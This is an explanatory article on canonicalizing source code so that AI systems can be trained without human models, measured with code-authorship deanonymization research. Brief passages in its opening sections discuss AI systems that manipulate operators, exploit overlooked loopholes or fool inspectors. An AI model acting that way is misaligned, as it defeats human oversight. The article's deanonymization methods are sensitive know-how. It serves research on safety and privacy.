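# Measuring the human information left in canonicalized code

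## Why code is stripped of human traces and how the result is tested

Canonicalization rewrites computer programs into a standard form, so that different ways of writing the same thing come out looking alike. Every compiler does some of it when turning source code into machine instructions. It may also be useful in AI safety. Some researchers would like to see powerful AI systems that lack *human models*, meaning any internal representation that a system uses to predict or explain how people think or behave. Such a system would have to learn from technical data, and code is an obvious source because there is a great deal of it and most of it concerns machines. But people wrote much of it and left traces of themselves, from jokes in the comments to a preference for one kind of loop over another. Canonicalization removes some of those traces. To find out how many remain, one can borrow methods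 that computer security researchers have long used to try to identify who wrote anonymous programs.

### The case against human models, and the reply

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give reasons for caution about building AI systems that model humans. Their main example is a system that designs a transit network for a new city. Its makers first run it on made-up cities and inspect the designs, which look good. If the system knows about transit and nothing about people, the designs probably look good because they are good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, the designs may please the inspectors more than they serve the passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this using mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement meant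 to check them, so the audit is less independent. Some of the problem remains without human models, because designers who reject bad-looking outputs and rebuild the system still slowly select for outputs that fool them, but Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a bug could leave a system pursuing the wrong objective without limit. They argue that this would be less bad if the objective concerned puzzles rather than human preferences. In their toy example, a flipped sign turns a system that seeks what people want into one that seeks the opposite. A system with a good model of human psychology can also manipulate people more easily, because it can better infer which loopholes its operators will overlook. And a system that pursues human values gives hostile actors something to threaten. More speculatively, a detailed enough simulation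 of a person might itself matter morally, and a system built to predict agents might come to contain agent-like parts, though they think this last effect is small.

The main objection to avoiding human models is that it also limits human oversight. People can judge a system on its results alone, such as whether a proof checks or a protein folds as predicted, and that feedback need not carry much information about them. But feedback on how the system reached its results conveys what the overseers find reasonable and what they tend to miss, so a system that learns from it learns about them. A developer who avoids human models therefore gives up much of this closer supervision, which might have prevented more harm than the human models would cause. Avoiding human models also makes systems less useful. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that nobody knows how to specify useful tasks in complex domains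 without some model of what people want.

A defender can answer that a complete ban on thoughts about people is easier to enforce than a partial one. With good inspection tools, it may be feasible to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but it is harder to distinguish harmless thoughts about people from manipulative ones, because both draw on the same knowledge. This answer depends heavily on the training data. If the system inadvertently learns about people from the corpus, the developer loses oversight and usefulness without gaining the clear distinction that was supposed to justify the ban.

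### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turns the idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure that it is not modelling anything outside those subjects. The hope is that the system could solve problems such as protein folding but would be far less able to deceive people, because it would lack complex models of human behaviour.

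Hubinger thinks that even the best possible STEM AIs would probably have instrumental goals at odds with humans, and that a model that considers only its sandbox could build other models that consider things beyond the sandbox. Unlike the other ten proposals, the plan also rules out using the AI for research on aligning AI with people, because its safety depends on the AI not reasoning about people at all. STEM AIs could therefore speed up technology, including more dangerous AI, without making that AI any more likely to be aligned.

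The proposal does not specify where the abstract problems come from. Kumar and Garrabrant had already observed that even generic puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. They thought that a system trained in a procedurally generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Code from public repositories is somewhere between these two kinds of training data, and canonicalization is an attempt to make it more like data from the virtual world.

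Even a perfectly clean corpus would control only what a system learns in training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data, found that the filtered models lacked the knowledge internally but could still use it when someone supplied it in context, for example through a search tool. A STEM AI that never learned about people from its corpus could presumably still use a psychology textbook if given one in context.

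### One function in four forms

The C function below is adapted from a sample that Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015) used to illustrate syntax trees in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*. The comment and the error message are additions. `MAX` is a constant set to 100 elsewhere in the program.

```c
int foo(int x) {        // ask Marta before changing
    if (x < 0 || x > MAX) {
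        puts("oops, bad input");
        return -1;
    }
    int ret = bar(x);
    if (ret != 0)
        return -1;
    else return 1;
}
```

The function rejects numbers outside 0 to 100, passes the others to another function, `bar`, and reports whether `bar` succeeded. Almost anything in it could be a clue to its author. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) sorts such clues into layout (indentation, the position of braces), lexical features (the words and symbols used, such as the name `ret`) and syntactic features (how the author combines the constructs of the language). The table shows what happens to some of these clues in three further forms of the program.

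| In the source | Syntax tree | Optimized LLVM IR | Stripped executable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment, spacing | gone | gone | gone |
| Local name `ret` | stays unless renamed | gone, unless debugging data keep it | gone |
| Needless `else`, order of the two range checks | stays | gone | gone |
| Function name `foo` | stays unless renamed | stays | gone |
| Text of the error message | stays | stays | stays |
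| Call to `puts` | stays | stays | stays, if the library loads at run time |
| File name, compiler version | depends on the tool | usually present | compiler version often present |

An *abstract syntax tree* (AST) shows a program's grammatical structure. The tree for `foo` has a function node at the top. Below it is an "if" node, whose condition is an "or" node with two comparisons as its branches. The leaves are individual names and numbers. The tree omits comments and spacing but preserves a programmer's habits in structuring code. For example, the `else` near the end of `foo` is unnecessary because the line before it already leaves the function, and many programmers would omit it. Others would test for `x > MAX` first. Each choice gives a slightly different tree. The tree also depends on the parser. The one that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used can handle incomplete code and leaves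 `MAX` in the tree as a name, while a compiler would have replaced it with 100 before building its tree.

An *intermediate representation* (IR) is the form a compiler uses between source code and machine code. LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, has one that people can read. With optimization switched on, and with some technical attributes trimmed, `foo` comes out roughly like this:

```llvm
@.str = constant [16 x i8] c"oops, bad input\00"

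define i32 @foo(i32 %0) {
  %2 = icmp ugt i32 %0, 100
  br i1 %2, label %3, label %5
3:
  %4 = call i32 @puts(ptr @.str)
  br label %9
5:
  %6 = call i32 @bar(i32 %0)
  %7 = icmp eq i32 %6, 0
  %8 = select i1 %7, i32 1, i32 -1
  br label %9
9:
  %10 = phi i32 [ -1, %3 ], [ %8, %5 ]
  ret i32 %10
}
```

Numbers have replaced `x` and `ret`. The two range checks have become one comparison, the `icmp ugt` line, because a negative number read as unsigned is larger than 100. It no longer matters which check the programmer wrote first. The `select` line stands for the final if-else, and the version without `else` would have produced the same line. Here the compiler has made different ways of writing the same thing look alike. But "oops, bad input" is still there word for word, and so is the programmer's decision to print a message when a silent error code would have been enough. The control flow,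 with its early check and separate exit for bad input, also survives.

Metadata can undo much of this. An LLVM IR file normally records the source file's name. If the programmer asked for debugging information, it also holds the local variable names and the working directory's path, which often includes a user name. Without optimization, the two comparisons also stay separate and `ret` keeps its own slot in memory.

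Assembly language lists the instructions for a particular processor. Compiling to assembly introduces new variation, because the same function looks different under another compiler or optimization setting. These differences are *toolchain artefacts*, which come from the tools and don't reflect the author's style. Once the program is an executable file, a standard utility can remove the table that holds names such as `foo`. The name `puts` has to stay if the program loads the C library at run time, because the loader looks the function up by name.

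In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015) used disassemblers to recover instructions, strings, symbols and control-flow graphs from executables. They also decompiled the executables into C-like code and parsed it into syntax trees. The decompiled code only roughly resembled the original, with 70 lines of source becoming about 900 on average. Compilation removes less evidence of authorship than this output suggests, since their classifier still picked the right author out of 100 in up to 96% of cases when the symbol information was left in.

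### The basic test

The test scrubs the code, then checks whether an *adversary* can recover a secret from the scrubbed code alone. The adversary is a classifier, probe or other procedure. The secret may be who wrote the program, which group the author belongs to, or a fact about people in general that doesn't depend on who the author is.

For individuals, the usual adversary is an *authorship classifier*, a model trained on labelled programs to name the author of a new one. Quiring and colleagues give the standard formulation. For a program *x*, the classifier computes a score *g<sub>y</sub>(x)* for every candidate author *y*, and its answer is the candidate with the highest score:

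*f(x) = argmax<sub>y</sub> g<sub>y</sub>(x)*

To test a scrubbing step *T*, one gives the classifier *T(x)* in place of *x* and counts how often *f(T(x))* is the true author.

That count has to be compared with the *chance rate*, the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 1/*n* for *n* equally likely authors. With 100 authors and nine programs each, blind guessing would get about 9 of the 900 right, and rarely more than 18. An adversary that got 45 right would be only 5% accurate, too low to identify authors reliably, but five times the chance rate and good evidence that the scrubbed code still carries information about its authors. If some authors have more programs than others, a fairer baseline is the accuracy of always naming the author with the most programs. If the adversary may offer a shortlist of ten names, as in some experiments in *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize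 from Competitions to Classrooms* (Yemets and Horváth, 2026), the chance rate rises to 10/*n*.

Most such experiments assume a closed world, in which the true author is always among the candidates. Yemets and Horváth object that a teacher checking homework can't assume this. The assumption is less of a problem when testing a scrubber, because it makes the adversary's job easier, and an audit should err in the adversary's favor.

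The experimenter must also keep the tools constant. Caliskan and colleagues compiled their training and test programs with the same compiler and settings, because otherwise the classifier might have learned to recognize the compiler instead of the author.

### Google Code Jam and held-out tasks

Much of the evidence on authorship comes from Google Code Jam, a programming contest that ran from 2003 to 2022. Contestants solved algorithmic problems within a time limit, and the successful ones moved on to harder rounds. Solutions from 2008 onwards appeared on the contest's website. Princeton CITP's *Anonymous programmers can be identified by analyzing coding style* (2015) describes how researchers collected the C++ code of more than 100,000 contestants, with their usernames.

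Having all the candidates solve the same problems is useful because a classifier then can't tell them apart by what their code does. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary collaborators, Bob, who writes a project's user interface, and Alice, who writes its network code. A classifier could distinguish their files by function alone, so its accuracy would not measure differences in style.

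To fully prevent a classifier from succeeding by matching duplicate code, the experimenter must also hold out whole tasks, training on some problems and testing on a problem that appears nowhere in the training set. Some Code Jam problems came in two stages, a small input and a large one, and a contestant might submit nearly identical code for both. If one copy were in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier could simply match them. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore kept only the small-input solutions, and in their controlled experiments they tested on an unseen problem each time.

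Quiring and colleagues built a dataset of 1,632 files, in which 204 authors each solved the same eight tasks. In each round of the experiment, the classifier trains on seven tasks (1,428 files) and is tested on the eighth (204 files, one per author). Each task is held out once, and the reported accuracy is the average over the eight rounds. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020), which evaluates a canonicalizer for source code, uses the same files and splits, so its results can be compared directly with the earlier ones.

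Not every Code Jam experiment gives all authors the same problems. When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues switched from 250 authors who had solved the same nine problems to 250 authors from different years, with nine random solutions each, accuracy rose by about three percentage points. They suspected that the mixture of problems was helping the classifier. It may also have helped on their largest dataset, which has 1,600 participants from 2008 to 2014. *Authorship Attribution of Source Code* (2020) reuses that dataset, holding out one solution per author at a time.

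*OCEAN* (2024), a paper on identifying authors in less controlled settings, points out that many Code Jam files also contain automatically generated comments with an author tag, which makes attribution trivial. These tags inflate accuracy on the raw source. Converting the code to any syntax tree removes them, and the resulting drop in accuracy makes the scrubber look better at hiding style than it is. Experimenters should delete comments before measuring accuracy on the raw source.

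Contest code is also unusual. Its authors are mostly experienced and work alone, without a house style, and they often reuse personal templates and macros across problems. Yemets and Horváth trained the same kind of classifier on contest solutions and on university coursework. It identified the right author 70.7% of the time among the 1,000 most active contestants, but only 0.2% of the time among 690 students, where chance was 0.14%. The students had written fewer and shorter programs, often from shared templates, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause. The strong signal in Code Jam is useful for testing a scrubber, because surviving traces are easier to detect there than in most code. But the percentages are specific to the contest, and a developer with a corpus of ordinary repositories would have to measure again.

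## Identifying authors from source code and syntax trees

An authorship classifier relies on measured features of a program, so scrubbing can lower its accuracy only by changing those features. Researchers commonly group them into layout, lexical and syntactic features. Converting a program to a syntax tree removes the layout features, but how much it removes of the lexical and syntactic ones depends on details that researchers leave vague in many experiments.

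### The three feature families

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used only six layout features, including the share of a file taken up by tabs and whether most opening braces start a new line. They used far more lexical features because they counted each distinct word in the code separately, which meant about 55,000 words for 250 authors with nine files each. Other lexical features are ratios, such as the number of comments or functions relative to the length of the file. The syntactic features come from the syntax tree: how deeply it nests, how often each of 58 node types occurs, and which nodes sit directly under which others.

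The third label, "syntactic", also covers the words in the leaves of the tree, including names the programmer chose. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that pairs of connected nodes were the most revealing features, and there are about 45,000 of these pairs for the same 250 authors. Since 58 node types allow at most 3,364 ordered pairs, most of the 45,000 must involve the contents of a leaf. A classifier that uses only "syntactic" features may therefore still identify someone by a favourite variable name.

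*Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026), a survey of 47 studies, adds two more families of features. Structural features describe how a programmer divides a program into functions and classes. Semantic features describe choices such as which algorithm or data structure to use and what the names refer to. Reformatting changes neither. Renaming can remove the clues in the names' meanings, but not those in the algorithm or the division into functions.

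### A random forest

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues started with close to 120,000 features for their 250 authors. Most were useless or worse, because a rare word can single out an author by accident. They therefore kept a feature only if it had positive *information gain*:

*IG(A, M<sub>i</sub>) = H(A) − H(A | M<sub>i</sub>)*

*H(A)* is the entropy of the author label, the uncertainty in bits about who wrote the code before anyone looks at it. *H(A | M<sub>i</sub>)* is the uncertainty left once feature *i* is known. With four equally likely authors, the entropy is 2 bits. If two of them always indent with tabs and two with spaces, knowing the indentation leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the gain is 1 bit. If all four use tabs, the gain is zero and the selection drops the feature. The selection kept 928 features, of which about 55% were lexical, 44% syntactic and 1% layout.

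The classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees (unrelated to syntax trees) whose predictions are combined by vote. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a program, such as whether the word `ret` makes up more than a certain share of it, and the results determine which author it predicts. Each of the 300 trees was trained on a different random sample of the training programs. At each branching, training considered only a small random subset of the features, about log *M* + 1 out of *M*, and used the one that best separated the authors. The randomness makes the trees err in different ways, so their errors tend to cancel out in the vote.

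The share of votes also measures confidence. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a forest on 30 authors and tested it on 420 programs by other people. The forest had to attribute each program to one of the 30, but the chosen author never got more than 14.7% of the votes, so a threshold of 15% would have rejected all 420 programs.

The random forest identified 250 programmers with 98% accuracy when each had solved a random mixture of problems, and with 95% when all had solved the same nine. For 1,600 programmers, the paper's abstract gives 94% and its detailed results give 92.8%, where chance is 0.06%. The largest earlier experiment the researchers knew of in 2015 had 46 programmers and reached 67% accuracy. The features selected on the 2014 contest also identified 250 contestants from 2012 with 96.8% accuracy, so they were not specific to the group used to select them.

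A smaller experiment with 62 authors tested the feature families separately. Accuracy was 97.7% with all features, 96.1% with only the syntactic ones and 88.9% without them. Reformatting would hardly have reduced this classifier's accuracy. Renaming might have reduced it more, because the leaves of the syntax trees contain names, but accuracy among 20 authors stayed at about 99% after a simple obfuscator changed the names and stripped the spaces.

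Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also concluded that skilled programmers are easier to identify. They compared 62 contestants who had solved exactly 14 problems with 62 who had solved only seven. On seven easy problems, the classifier's accuracy was 95.6% for the stronger group and 91.2% for the weaker one. On the stronger group's seven harder problems it was 99.3%, which suggests that difficult tasks also bring out more individual style. But the gap between the groups on the easy problems is about 19 files out of 434, and it shrank to about five out of 372 when they repeated the comparison with people who had solved 12 and six problems. The stronger contestants also wrote longer programs, averaging 76 lines against 68, which gives a classifier more code to learn from. The finding may well be right, but skill is not the only possible explanation for the gap.

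### Paths through the tree

Single nodes and connected pairs capture little of a tree's larger shape. A later approach follows paths from one leaf to another. In the C function `foo`, the range check is `x < 0 || x > MAX`. From the leaf `0`, one can climb to its comparison, on to the "or" node, and down through the other comparison to `MAX`. A *path-context* records the path together with the words at its two ends:

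*(0, comparison ↑ or ↓ comparison, MAX)*

A programmer who checked the upper limit first would produce *(MAX, comparison ↑ or ↓ comparison, 0)*. If the tree labels both comparisons alike, the path is the same whichever limit is checked first, and only the words at the ends show the order. Replacing those words with placeholders would hide this habit, but not a needless `else`, which adds a node and so changes the paths.

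The neural network code2vec, originally designed to predict the name of a function from its body, takes a collection of path-contexts as input. It looks up a vector of numbers for the first word, the path and the last word, joins the three vectors, and compresses them into a single context vector *c<sub>i</sub>*. It then gives each context a weight and adds them up:

*α<sub>i</sub> = exp(c<sub>i</sub> · a) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(c<sub>j</sub> · a)*, and *v = Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub>*

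The vector *a* is learned, and contexts whose vectors point in its direction get more weight. The result *v* represents the whole file, and a final layer turns it into a probability for each author. Training adjusts the word vectors, the path vectors, *a* and the layers together to raise the true author's probability.

*Authorship Attribution of Source Code* compares this network with a random forest that counts the same paths and words separately. On 70 Python authors from Google Code Jam, with ten files each, the forest reached 95.9% accuracy and the network 72.3%. On 1,600 C++ authors, the figures were 94.8% and 79.3%. The network does worse because it has too many parameters to learn from so little code. The Python files contain about 32,000 distinct words and paths, each with a vector of 64 numbers, so the network must fit about two million parameters from 560 training files. On 40 single-author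 Java projects, with a median of 54 files each, the two were nearly level at 98.5% and 97.9%.

### What formatting and minification remove

Balla, Gabbrielli and Zacchiroli (2024), in *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification*, measured how much ordinary clean-up tools reduce this kind of accuracy. They started with the same 70 Python authors and dropped 11 whose files didn't all parse, leaving 59 who had each solved the same ten problems. They used six of each author's files for training, two for tuning and two for testing.

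They fed code2vec a *concrete syntax tree* (CST), which keeps the parentheses, commas and equals signs that an abstract tree discards. They also ran the programs through Black, a tool that rewrites Python in one fixed format, and separately through Python Minifier, which deletes unneeded characters and shortens names, retraining the classifier from scratch each time. In another run, they used abstract syntax trees of the original programs. Random guessing would be right 1.7% of the time.

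| Version | Programmer's names | Text of string literals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, concrete tree | kept | kept | 67.9% |
| Formatted with Black, concrete tree | kept | kept | 52.7% |
| Minified, concrete tree | longer ones shortened | kept | 50.0% |
| Original, abstract tree | probably kept | probably kept | 51.0% |

They removed comments, including any jokes and author tags, before building the paths. Names and literals still contributed to the 68%, because each path-context in the concrete tree has the original words at its ends. In Balla and colleagues' sample program, the minifier renames both `function` and `result` to `A` but leaves the text "Result:" and the call to `print` unchanged.

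It is less clear what the abstract tree contained, because Balla and colleagues don't list the words it kept. They modelled that run on *Authorship Attribution of Source Code*, where the path-contexts include the words in the leaves, so names and literals probably stayed. The 51% therefore can't be read as the accuracy from grammar alone. They report no run in which placeholders replaced every name and literal, which would be the most useful test for someone auditing canonicalized code.

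Balla and colleagues attribute the concrete syntax tree's advantage to layout. This is probably only partly right, because their paths run between tokens, and the blank space between tokens is not a token. The formatter Black also changes quotation marks and parentheses, which the concrete tree records and the abstract tree mostly drops. That would explain why formatting the code and switching to the abstract tree led to nearly the same accuracy.

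The last three rows of the table are too close to rank. The test set had 118 files, so the difference between 52.7% and 50.0% is about three files. The fall from 68% is about 18 to 21 files, which is harder to attribute to chance. Shortening the names seems to have reduced this classifier's accuracy very little after formatting had already lowered it, but code2vec may have made poor use of the names. To save memory, Balla and colleagues gave it a random sample of 200 paths per file out of roughly 7,000.

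A stronger classifier, a random forest, reached 95.9% on the full set of 70 authors, also using abstract trees with the words in their leaves. It had eight training files per author instead of six, but that can hardly account for a difference of 45 points. Most of the abstract tree's apparent anonymity came from using a weaker classifier. An auditor should also treat the 50% for minified code as a lower bound.

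### Attribution by language models

Newer classifiers start from models already trained on code. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) fine-tuned seven such models, which means they continued training them on the narrower task of naming a program's author. They added a layer to each model that turns its internal summary of a program into a score for each candidate. When a program was too long for a model, they split it into pieces and added up the scores. They compared the models with the same code2vec-type network on six datasets with 463 developers in total.

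| Dataset | Authors | Best fine-tuned model | code2vec-type network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Jam, C++ | 20 | 100% | 90% |
| Code Jam, Java | 74 | 99% | 94% |
| Code Jam, Python | 66 | 98% | 71% |
| GitHub, C | 66 | 96% | 77% |
| GitHub, Java | 39 | 100% | 97% |
| LeetCode, six languages | 198 | 74% | 32% |

The figures are rounded. LeetCode is a website where people practise short programming problems. Its most active author in this dataset wrote about 4% of the programs, so always guessing that person would be right about 4% of the time. DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion parameters, was best or tied for best on every dataset. Pretraining helps most when there is little code from each author, which is also when code2vec performs poorly.

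Other models need no training on the candidate authors. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose language models two C++ contest programs for different problems and asked whether the same person had written both. The test was *zero-shot*, meaning the prompt contained no solved examples. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were right up to about 89% of the time, where chance was 50%. Smaller open models did much worse, and one answered "same author" almost every time.

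They then tried *few-shot* prompts, which contain a few labelled examples. Each prompt gave the model one to three programs by each of three to ten candidates and asked it to attribute a new program to one of them or answer that none of them wrote it. "None" was correct half the time, so always giving that answer would score 50%. Gemini reached 88.5% with three candidates and two programs each, and 80% with ten candidates and one program each. GPT-4o scored at most 71.5% here, though it had matched Gemini on pairs.

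Hundreds of candidates don't fit into one prompt, so Choi and colleagues ran a tournament. They split 500 GitHub authors into groups of up to 12, with one C++ file per author, and asked a language model which file in each group was closest in style to the unknown one. They regrouped the winners and repeated the comparison until one author was left, narrowing the field from 500 to 42, then four, then one. The true author survived the first round about 92% of the time and won about 65% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. Among 686 Java authors, GPT-4o picked the right one 68.7% of the time and Gemini 50%. Each attribution cost about $1.60. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

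All of these language models were given ordinary source code, including names and formatting, so their accuracies are a baseline for comparison with scrubbed code and don't show what would survive scrubbing. They do make older results look less reassuring, because if code2vec gets only half the authors right after some transformation, a fine-tuned model might get most of them.

### Real repositories and short fragments

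Accuracy on GitHub is high when each author has a separate project, but a classifier can then succeed by recognizing the project's vocabulary, libraries and helper functions. *Authorship Attribution of Source Code* calls these surroundings the *work context* and measures their influence in IntelliJ IDEA, a large programming environment with hundreds of contributors. The researchers collected newly written methods (functions belonging to a class) and divided each developer's methods into training and test sets by folder. Using the same methods and developers, the neural classifier reached 48% accuracy when the two sets could come from neighbouring folders, but only 22% when they had to come from distant parts of the project.

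The same network had scored about 98% on the 40 single-author projects. Accuracy fell partly because the samples were shorter, since a method contains much less code than a file. But the folder experiment shows that much of what looked like personal style was context. Context may also have helped in the tournament by Choi and colleagues, because they used only repositories with a single contributor, and an author's reference file and test file could come from the same project.

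When the researchers trained on one period of a developer's work and tested on later ones, accuracy also fell as the interval grew, to less than a third at the longest intervals. Developers change their habits, but the project changed too, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

Shared coding conventions make colleagues' code harder to tell apart. *Stylometry for real-world expert coders* describes an experiment by Kurtukova and colleagues on snippets of up to 1,000 characters, in which accuracy was 95% for inexperienced authors with varied styles and below 50% for experts who followed coding standards. Experts in a contest can write in any style, while experts on a team have a style guide and reviewers, which may explain the apparent conflict with the finding about skilled contestants. The paper's own classifier, trained on short Python functions from well-regarded open-source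 projects, distinguished five authors with 69% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. It reached 71% on five authors it had never trained on, using labelled examples of their code for comparison.

A short fragment contains fewer choices. DeepSeek-Coder correctly attributed 50% of LeetCode programs of at most 50 tokens (the small units into which a model divides text) and 82% of those of 501 to 1,000 tokens. Dipongkor and colleagues found that the task can also leave little room for style. In C++, one of the problems with the most misattributed solutions was to check whether a number is a power of two. There are two standard methods, and most people submit the faster one, so their programs are nearly identical. The researchers use the same idea to explain why accuracy was 95% in C# but 72% in C++. A simpler explanation is that the C# programs came from four authors and the C++ programs from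 142.

Even short fragments of code can often be traced to their author. Dauber and colleagues applied the 2015 random forest to GitHub fragments that averaged 4.9 lines, according to Balla and colleagues, and it identified the right author out of 104 almost half the time.

### How contest code can mislead

Of the 47 studies that Horváth and colleagues surveyed, 25 used Google Code Jam. Accuracy on this dataset can overstate accuracy on other code. Contestants reuse their own templates and often write all their files within a few weeks, so their style changes little between the training and test files. Language models may also have been trained on the published solutions, so Choi and colleagues collected fresh GitHub code for their tournament.

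But contest code can also make leakage look smaller than it is. Contestants solve the same problems, so their choice of subject can't help identify them. In a corpus of repositories, an adversary could use a developer's usual subject matter or preferred library as clues, which are also identity leakage if they survive the scrubbing. A contest author also typically supplies only about ten files, while 21 of the IntelliJ developers had each written more than 10,000 methods. An adversary who can pool many fragments known to share an author has far more evidence than any single test file provides.

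## Identifying authors from compiled code

Caliskan and colleagues identified who wrote compiled programs with 96% accuracy among 100 authors, which is the best-known evidence that coding style survives compilation. Other researchers who repeated the experiment got lower accuracy and found that some of the classifier's clues were unrelated to style.

### From machine code to 53 features

Caliskan and colleagues took nine C++ solutions from each of 100 Google Code Jam contestants. They compiled the programs for 32-bit Intel processors without optimization and kept the symbol table, the part of an executable that lists the names of its functions and global variables. They then ran two disassemblers and a decompiler on each file.

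A disassembler translates machine code into assembly language. ndisasm is a very simple disassembler that decodes a file from the first byte to the last, so it also decodes data as if it were instructions. Caliskan and colleagues knew this but thought a statistical classifier might tolerate the errors. radare2 parses the layout of an executable, so it can also extract symbol names, the strings the code refers to, and control-flow graphs, which show how the program can jump from one block of instructions to another. They used Hex-Rays to decompile the code and a parser to turn its output into syntax trees.

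Most of the features were counts. Caliskan and colleagues counted single tokens in the assembly code, pairs and triples of tokens within a line, and sequences of six tokens spanning two lines. Before counting, they replaced every hexadecimal number with a placeholder so that a rare constant couldn't single out a program. They also counted blocks and connected pairs of blocks in the control-flow graphs, words in the decompiled code, and nodes in the syntax trees.

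This gave them about 705,000 features for 900 programs, far too many for a random forest. With all of them, accuracy was just above 30%, probably because the trees often had to choose among features that were zero for nearly every program. Selecting features by information gain left fewer than 2,000 and raised accuracy to 90%. A second step kept 53 features that correlated strongly with the author but weakly with one another, and a forest of 500 trees reached 96% with these. The training set never contained the test problem.

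Caliskan and colleagues selected the features on the same programs they used for testing, which can inflate accuracy. They therefore applied the same 53 features to 100 other contestants, and accuracy was again 96%. This shows that the features were not peculiar to the first group, but it doesn't rule out a clue that runs through the whole dataset, such as the way its files are named. Of the 53 features, 35 came from ndisasm (which can't tell data from instructions), 10 from the decompiled code and 8 from radare2.

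The method also worked on larger groups and with less training data. Accuracy was 83% among 600 contestants, where chance is 0.17%, and 65% among 100 contestants with only one training program each. Accuracy was also 65% on code from 50 GitHub authors, compiled file by file.

### Optimization, stripping and obfuscation

Caliskan and colleagues repeated the 100-author experiment on executables that they had transformed further.

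| Executable | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No optimization | 96% |
| Optimization level 1 | 93% |
| Optimization level 2 | 89% |
| Optimization level 3 | 89% |
| No optimization, symbols stripped | 72% |
| Obfuscated | 88% |

Stripping deletes the symbol table and leaves the instructions unchanged, yet it reduced accuracy by 24 percentage points. Obfuscation reduced accuracy by only eight points, although the obfuscator replaced instructions with equivalent ones, added fake branches, and flattened the control flow. Flattening puts a function's blocks side by side under one dispatcher, which removes the original nesting. None of these changes affects function names or message text, so the results suggest that the classifier depended more on names than on the structure of the code.

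These figures may still understate what a determined adversary could achieve. Caliskan and colleagues reused features they had selected on unoptimized executables with symbols, and they expected better results from selecting new features for each condition.

*On the Feasibility of Malware Authorship Attribution* (Alrabaee, Shirani and colleagues, 2017) reports an independent test of the same method, with a very different result for obfuscation. The test covered 50 authors with eight programs each. The score, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision, was 0.79 on ordinary executables and 0.24 after control-flow flattening. The paper attributes the drop to the difficulty of decompiling flattened code. Caliskan and colleagues had trained their classifier on obfuscated programs, but Alrabaee and colleagues don't specify whether they did. If they trained only on ordinary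 code, that could account for much of the difference, because the classifier would look for patterns that flattening had destroyed.

### The reconstruction test

Alrabaee and colleagues illustrate how much decompiled code can differ from its source with a function that originally contained a `switch` with three cases, one `if` and two variables. After decompilation, it had no `switch` but four `if` statements, two `goto` statements and four variables. To investigate how any style could survive such changes, Caliskan and colleagues tried to predict the features of the source from those of the decompiled code.

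They chose the 150 source features that were most informative about authorship, such as how often certain words and tree nodes occur. For each program they compared the values in the source with the values of the same features in the decompiled code, using cosine similarity:

*cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)*

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and, for counts, which can't be negative, 0 when the lists have no non-zero features in common. The average similarity between the source and decompiled features was 0.35. The researchers then trained random forests to predict each source feature from all the decompiled features. The predicted source features had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true ones. Such a predictor could learn, for instance, that a certain mixture of `if` and `goto` usually comes from a `switch`.

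The rise from 0.35 to 0.81 exaggerates how much the predictor learned about individual programs. Suppose two programs have the feature counts (10, 4, 1) and (8, 6, 1). A predictor that ignored its input and always gave their average, (9, 5, 1), would have a similarity of 0.99 to both. Caliskan and colleagues compare the 0.81 only with the 0.35, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from learning what a typical contest program looks like.

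They also report the correlation between predicted and true values for each feature, which is more informative because predicting the same value every time would earn no credit. The correlation ranged from −0.12 to 0.69 and averaged 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in a feature. Some of the source style is recoverable, then, but much less than one might think from the 0.81. Comparing scrubbed code with the original feature by feature would miss even this part, because it has moved into other features.

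### A replication and its misread data

Ali, Bilgis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*, reran the experiment with the original code and, where possible, the same versions of the tools. They couldn't get the original dataset, which its owners had withheld for privacy reasons, so they built a similar one from 647 Code Jam contestants who had solved the same nine problems. Accuracy was 63% for 100 authors, down from 96% in the original experiment, and 82% for 20 authors, down from 99%. It also varied widely between samples, from 70% to 89% across the five groups of 20 authors.

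To find out which features the classifier relied on, they computed Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. They looked at the ten most important features for each of ten authors, five whom the best model had identified with high confidence and five whom the worst model had misidentified. This gave 64 distinct features, of which 33 came from ndisasm. Of those 33, 29 came from data that ndisasm had decoded as if it were instructions.

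Ali and colleagues were puzzled to find the Intel instructions `insb` and `outsd` among the top features, because ordinary programs rarely use either. They traced the instructions to the symbol table. There, ndisasm had decoded names as sequences of meaningless instructions, because the letter "l" has the same byte value as `insb` and "o" has the same value as `outsd`. The classifier had learned which sequences went with which author.

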